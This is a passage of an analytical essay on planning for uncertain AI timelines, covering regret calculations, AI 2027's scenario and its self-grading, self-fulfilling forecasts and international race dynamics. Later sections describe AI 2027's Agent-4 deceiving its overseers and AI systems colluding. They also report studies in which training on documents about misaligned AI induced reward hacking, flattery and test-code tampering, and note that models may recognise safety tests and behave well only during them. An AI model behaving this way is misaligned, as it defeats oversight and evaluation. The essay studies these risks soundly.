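compared with about 43 for the mixed plan and 26 for the long-term one. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the long-term plan is best at 54.5, followed by the mixed plan at about 48 and the sprint at 30. The mixed plan comes second both times.

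The terrorism insurance study suggests asking which probabilities would justify each plan. If the probability not assigned to 2028 is split evenly between the other two dates, the sprint has the highest expected value when the chance of 2028 is above 54%. The long-term plan is best below about 29%, and the mixed plan is best in between. Two people who put the chance at 35% and 50% would therefore both choose the mixed plan, so they don't need to settle their disagreement to make this decision.

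These results depend on the invented benefits, especially the assumption that half an effort achieves more than half as much. That assumption fails for some safety work. If a company secures only half of its computers, a thief will use the other half. Suppose dividing the effort reduces the mixed plan's benefits to 10, 30 and 40. For every date, the company would then do better on average by tossing a coin to choose between the sprint and the long-term plan. The mixed plan would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 50. A planner who looked only at maximum regret would therefore choose a bad plan, so expected values are worth checking too.

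### The case for planning across timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates when advanced AI might arrive, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* who is known for expecting advanced AI early, has a wide range. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050.

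Ord divides this forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. If we match the current term to 2028 in the invented example, the next two to 2033 and the rest to 2045, the expected values are about 37 for the sprint, 42 for the long-term plan and 45 for the mixed plan. So even someone who thinks 2028 is the most likely year could reject a plan made only for 2028.

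Ord also thinks that a later arrival would change what work is useful. By 2035 the leading AI companies, the technology and the political order may be different, and China may have its own advanced chip industry. He therefore advises people to be less enthusiastic about measures that depend on the details of today's world. This challenges nearcasting, since Magma's plan depends on many such details.

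Ord uses his own career to show that slow projects can still be worthwhile. He allows about five years for a book to have an effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. A book therefore keeps about 80% of its value, assuming it would be worthless if AI came first and unaffected otherwise. He adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quicker projects. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

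Convergence Analysis reaches a similar conclusion because forecasts are unreliable. It cites a large survey in which AI experts' answers changed substantially with the wording of the questions, so a company shouldn't base its whole plan on experts' probabilities. It recommends first testing strategies in several scenarios, then forecasting whatever the choice between them depends on. But it suggests starting with narrower problems, including short timelines, because the methods are easier to apply there.

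### When one near world is enough

Some people would leave 2045 out of the table. In early 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Without the 2045 column, the sprint's maximum regret falls from 65 to 10, compared with 20 for the mixed plan and 55 for the long-term plan. Most of the disagreement in this example is therefore about whether a late arrival is plausible enough to include, a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive.

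Others could keep all three dates but give the early one more weight. Karnofsky's argument from stakes supports this, because it implies that preparation may be worth more if AI arrives early and few people are ready. If results in the 2028 column count more than 3.25 times as much, the mixed plan's regret there rises above 65 (20 × 3.25), and the sprint has the smallest maximum regret. That ratio is high but not absurd, since one company's work could easily matter several times as much for 2028 if few others are preparing for that date and many will have time to prepare for 2045. The company should still explain how it chose the ratio, because a suitable weight can make almost any plan look best.

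A sprint is also easier to defend if the company can change course afterwards. The table treats the sprint as fixed, like the original water plan, but a company that sprints until the end of 2028 could switch to slower work with 16 years left before 2045. If switching raised the sprint's value in the 2045 column from 15 to more than 55, the sprint would have a smaller maximum regret than the mixed plan. To be able to switch, the company would have to avoid exhausting its staff, spending all its money, or predicting disaster so confidently that nobody listens to it in 2029. It should also keep a few slow projects going, much as Dutch planners keep land free beside a dike.

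Finally, one organisation can specialise if others cover the remaining dates. Ord's argument is mainly about the combined work of everyone trying to make the transition go well. He thinks governments and academics prepare too little for early AI, but suspects professionals already working on AI risk may focus on it too much. A small team with rare skills in securing data centres might reasonably plan only for 2028 while a university trains researchers for 2045. This doesn't work if every team plans only for early dates and assumes others are covering the later ones.

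### Why AI planners can't simply copy the method

Robust Decision Making is still best established in problems such as water and climate. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), a recent account by one of the method's creators, presents it as a way to test climate strategies. The closest work in AI policy consists mostly of hand-written scenarios, expert surveys and arguments like Ord's, without a model to calculate how a given plan would turn out.

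The main obstacle is that AI planners lack a tested model of their system, which water planners had. Water that enters a region must be used, stored or lost, and planners can compare a simulation with decades of measured rainfall and deliveries. They were deeply uncertain about the future climate, but much less uncertain about how a dry decade would affect their supply. AI planners are uncertain about both future conditions and their effects. In the growth model that DeepMind uses, whether automated research speeds itself up depends on a ratio that could be above or below one.

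Clarke and colleagues tried to build something closer to a model by mapping how 26 factors, each with its own set of smaller ones, affect the chance of an existential catastrophe. A planner could use the map to trace a policy's effect on that chance. But Convergence Analysis calls the map fragile, because it works only if its connections are correct, and the processes involved are complex and unprecedented. Running such a model a million times would not reveal a missing connection, because the connection would be missing from every simulated future. The large number of runs might also make people trust the result more than they should.

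AI companies could still use the method for smaller problems that they understand better. Suppose Magma wants to finish its safety tests before it loses its lead. It doesn't know whether the lead is 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, whether testing will take 2, 4, 8 or 16 months, or whether a rival will respond to the delay by speeding up and halving the lead. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 futures, and the tests finish too late in 24 of them. If Magma prepares a set of tests that takes half as long, the tests finish too late in 16.

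An employee could work this out in an afternoon, and the leadership could argue about each number. But the calculation covers only whether the tests finish in time. A shorter set of tests may miss a dangerous fault, and Magma can't estimate how often without a record of which tests have caught which faults in its earlier models.

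## AI 2027 and what happens when the people in a scenario read it

The companies and governments in plans for transformative AI can read those plans and change course. This effect of a forecast or plan on the events it describes is called reflexivity. Rainfall in Southern California, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the water agency has planned for. Reflexivity matters especially for nearcasts, since their readers may include the people who will make the decisions.

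### A race with two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known recent AI scenario, in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had anticipated American export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs in a shorter forecast in 2021. He then founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the group's material to make it more engaging.

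The group wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on past trends, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail. A vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

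In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China consolidates its AI research around a company called DeepCent and steals an OpenBrain model in February 2027, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. By September, OpenBrain's safety team sees signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

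In the "race" ending, they keep using it. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. The American and Chinese AI systems later arrange a sham peace treaty that serves only themselves, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. The company builds safer systems, takes over most of its American rivals' computing power, and regains its lead. Humanity survives, although a small committee may end up in control. Even in this ending, the two governments consider a mutual slowdown in December 2027 but do nothing. The following summer, they sign a treaty that their AI systems negotiated.

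Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They hoped to start a broad conversation and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In a footnote, they denied mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and said they hoped the events would not happen. They also wrote that neither ending was a recommendation. These statements make their intentions clear, but a scenario's effect depends on what its readers do.

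### Its readers and its grades

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not do the same. That worry was already common in Washington, so there is little reason to attribute it to the scenario. But his answer shows that someone can read a story in which racing leads to disaster and still see the rival as the main obstacle to stopping.

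Many readers also took the title as a firm prediction. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive. Their median dates, by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They had said so in a footnote, but in November 2025 they added a note near the top of the page to prevent misunderstandings.

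In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| AI scores 85% on a set of real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
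| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| Other companies are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. A preliminary analysis in July 2026 put the pace at "more like 75%".

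The difference matters because it moves the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, which is between 21 and 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take place between about the end of 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would be between August 2027 and autumn 2028. (The group expected growth in computing power to slow, and adjusted its first estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.)

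These grades are useful, though the authors graded their own predictions. The grades mostly cover things that one publication could hardly have changed in nine months, such as test scores and revenue. A publication could much more easily influence what governments do, and most of the predictions about governments concern 2027 and later.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay them all at once. Merton also noted the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", in which people's response to a prediction prevents it from coming true. For instance, drivers who hear a warning about a traffic jam may take another road, so the jam never forms.

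A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it in ways that change the outcome, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). The forecaster has to find a value that will be true after people have reacted to it. If the forecast is a probability, such a value must exist as long as the reaction has no sudden jumps. The true probability can't be lower than an announced 0 or higher than an announced 1, so the two must be equal at some value from 0 to 1.

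Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* that two countries will race to build transformative AI. If the governments respond to a higher figure by negotiating harder, the true probability might be 0.7 − 0.4*p*. The announcement comes true when

*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, so 1.4*p* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.5.

If they respond by speeding up their own programmes, the true probability might be 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Then

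*p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so 0.4*p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5.

| Announced probability | True probability if governments negotiate | True probability if governments speed up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Negotiating in response to a forecast dampens the risk of a race, while speeding up amplifies it. Suppose a technical breakthrough adds 0.1 to the probability of a race, regardless of what anyone announces. If governments respond to a higher forecast by negotiating, the correct forecast rises only to 0.8 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.57, because the extra negotiation cancels part of the increase. If they respond by speeding up, it rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, because every increase in the forecast causes more racing, which justifies a further increase.

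An accurate forecast can therefore be harmful. If silence has the same effect as announcing 0, a forecaster who correctly announces 0.5 lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.5 in the first case, but raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. In the first case, forecasters also have an incentive to exaggerate, since announcing 1 would reduce the risk to 0.3. Exaggerating would probably work only a few times before people stopped listening.

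In practice, nobody knows the reaction this precisely, and it may change abruptly. Suppose governments sign a treaty only if the announced risk is at least 0.5, and the treaty would cut the true risk from 0.8 to 0.2. Then no announcement can be correct, because announcing less than 0.5 leaves the true risk at 0.8, and announcing 0.5 or more lowers it to 0.2. Commitments with sharp thresholds, like some in AI companies' safety policies, could cause such abrupt changes.

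### Shell's briefings and Able Archer

Shell's planners chose some of their readers by briefing governments on the oil shortage the company expected. A government that took the briefing seriously could have stored oil and encouraged people to save energy, which would have made the crisis milder and the scenarios look exaggerated. But an oil producer with the same analysis would have seen how much it could gain by pumping less.

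Historians argue that Shell was also trying to shape British policy. Its analysis could still be right, but an official who heard it in private had no outside critics to consult and would have had to work out for himself where Shell's interests differed from Britain's.

NATO had less control over who saw its scenario. In November 1983, its staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In the imagined war, an enemy called Orange attacked and NATO eventually used nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence, already looking for signs of a surprise attack, watched the exercise. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

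Historians dispute how alarmed Soviet leaders were. A 1990 review for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Simon Miles, using archives from the former Warsaw Pact, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the leadership never seriously expected an attack. Even if Miles is right, the Soviet side had to judge from outside whether NATO was rehearsing or preparing to attack. Chinese officials would face a similar question if an American AI company's private exercise about sabotaging DeepCent leaked.

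### Whether race scenarios encourage racing

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could itself lead developers to neglect safety. *AI 2027* is an obvious target for this criticism. In it, a lead of a few months may decide who has military power, and China steals the most valuable American model. Chinese leaders want a slowdown in both endings, but only after they fall behind or begin to fear that they will. An American reader could easily conclude that the country should guard its lead and refuse to negotiate.

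The reply is that people can't cooperate to avoid a danger that nobody has described to them. In AI 2027's race ending, the American leaders get the victory they wanted and then everyone dies. A reader in any country who believes this has a strong reason to seek an agreement.

These two effects can occur in the same reader. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two countries. The model has four variables: the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on the values of these variables, both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the other tries to overtake it.

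A simpler calculation shows why a scenario could push either way. Suppose an official compares racing with a verified pause by both countries, which counts as zero. Racing gives a 60% chance of a victory worth 100 and a 10% chance of losing control, at a cost of 400. Its expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 20,

so racing looks better. If a scenario convinces the official that the chance of losing control is 20%, the value of racing falls to −20 and the pause looks better. But if it also convinces them that victory is worth 150, racing is worth 10 and looks better again. (All these numbers are invented.) *AI 2027* makes a vivid case for both claims, so its effect depends on which of them a reader finds more convincing.

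The official also has to believe that a verified pause is possible. AI 2027 discusses ways to check compliance, such as having inspectors confirm that chips are switched off, but the governments in the scenario don't trust these methods enough to use them. A reader who is frightened by the race and sees no workable agreement may decide that winning is the least bad option.

In July 2026 the group published an alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes its recommendation of an international agreement between all the major powers. The new scenario is close to a backcast, but it came 15 months after *AI 2027*, and many people who read the first may never read the second.

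### The replies to Amodei's essay

Anthropic's Dario Amodei provided a recent test of how people respond to such warnings. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

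Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research.

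His competitors responded well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise is still the best evidence that warnings enable coordination, because it was a specific commitment that matched another company's. It was also the easiest step, since a company can let evaluators in without slowing down.

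Governments were less receptive. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China. The New Indian Express similarly criticizes him for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. According to the Leuven model, a country that is behind stops trying to overtake when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't have this effect.

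Some commentators responded to the warning by arguing for racing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objected that Amodei hadn't shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Bauschard asked how large the lead would have to be and in which abilities, and why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

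Other critics focused on the author. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. As with Shell's briefings, the people who knew most about the danger also had a financial stake in the response.

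None of this shows that the essay made anyone race faster. Trump wanted to stay ahead of China before he heard of the essay, and most of the hostile replies restated existing positions. Amodei also can't take much credit for talks between the two governments, which by Chen's account were already planning to discuss AI safety in mid-September. The clearest result is that the companies, already worried about the same incident, moved a little closer together, while the two governments each found support in the essay for what they already believed.

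### AI systems as readers

Language models are also exposed to scenarios about AI, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet. This text includes stories about AI that deceives people and takes over, and a model might learn from these stories how an AI is expected to behave. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that science fiction tropes seem to turn up in the behaviour of real systems.

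Researchers have begun to test this. In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating on a task. The researchers generated one set of documents that described the company's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another that described it as not doing this. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. After further training on the first set, models flattered users and reasoned deceptively more often, and in some cases tried to overwrite the code that tested their work. The increases were mostly modest. The kind of training companies use before releasing a model removed the most serious behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

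Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the beginning of training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, and varied how much of the text was about well-behaved or misaligned AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't eliminate them.

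Both experiments support the claim that text about AI can influence a model's behaviour, but they don't show that a single scenario does. The researchers gave their models many documents with the same message, whereas a long scenario might contain 70,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training set of 10 trillion, or seven in a billion. If people write a thousand times as much about it, the share is still seven in a million. Developers can also filter such text out or add more about well-behaved AI, which seems a better remedy than asking people not to discuss the risks.

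A more specific danger is that a model which has read about a test, such as Karnofsky's staged chance to seize control, may recognise it and behave well until it is over. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain removes mentions of such tests from its training data, but the AI guesses that they exist anyway. Describing a general type of test therefore probably gives away little, but publishing the exact set-up may make the test useless.

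### Choices for an author

Anyone publishing a scenario has to decide which details will help readers more than they harm the plan. The main assumptions should be public so that outsiders can find the weak ones. The scenario's probability should be public too, preferably near the title, since many readers of *AI 2027* missed the footnote. If the scenario includes a rival, the writer could also publish a version in which the two sides reach an agreement, detailed enough to show officials what they would have to do. Releasing it alongside the warning would give frightened readers an alternative to racing.

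Some details are better kept private, including the exact design of safety tests, unpatched security flaws, and how long a company could hold out if a rival attacked it. Promises, such as a commitment to pause, need to be public because a rival can't match one it has never heard of. For material in between, the author could show a draft to critics from several companies and countries. This would provide some of the outside criticism that Shell's private briefings lacked, though the author should assume that a draft with many readers will leak.

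Grading a forecast is harder, because people's reactions can make it look better or worse than it was. Suppose a forecaster publishes a hundred separate warnings, each with a probability of 0.7. If the reactions follow the first formula above, only 42 of the events happen and the forecaster looks overconfident, although 70 would have happened without the warnings. If the reactions follow the second formula, 62 happen and the forecaster looks nearly right, although only 20 would have happened without the warnings.

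A company that makes many small internal forecasts could directly measure how sharing a forecast affects the outcome by choosing at random which ones to circulate, then comparing the results. It could do this with routine forecasts, such as which projects will finish late, but it shouldn't withhold urgent warnings.

Nobody can do that with a single scenario about the world. Its author can instead write conditional forecasts, such as "if the two governments have no agreement by June, they will each do the following", so that readers can grade the forecasts whose conditions were met. The author can also grade forecasts of test scores and computing power separately from those of political events, because the scenario is less likely to have affected test scores and computing power. Before publishing, the author could record how they expect each important reader to react and give the sealed record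 to someone independent. If a government then changes course, anyone can check the record to see whether the author predicted it. To find out whether the scenario caused the change, someone would still have to ask the officials and look at what they were planning before they read it.
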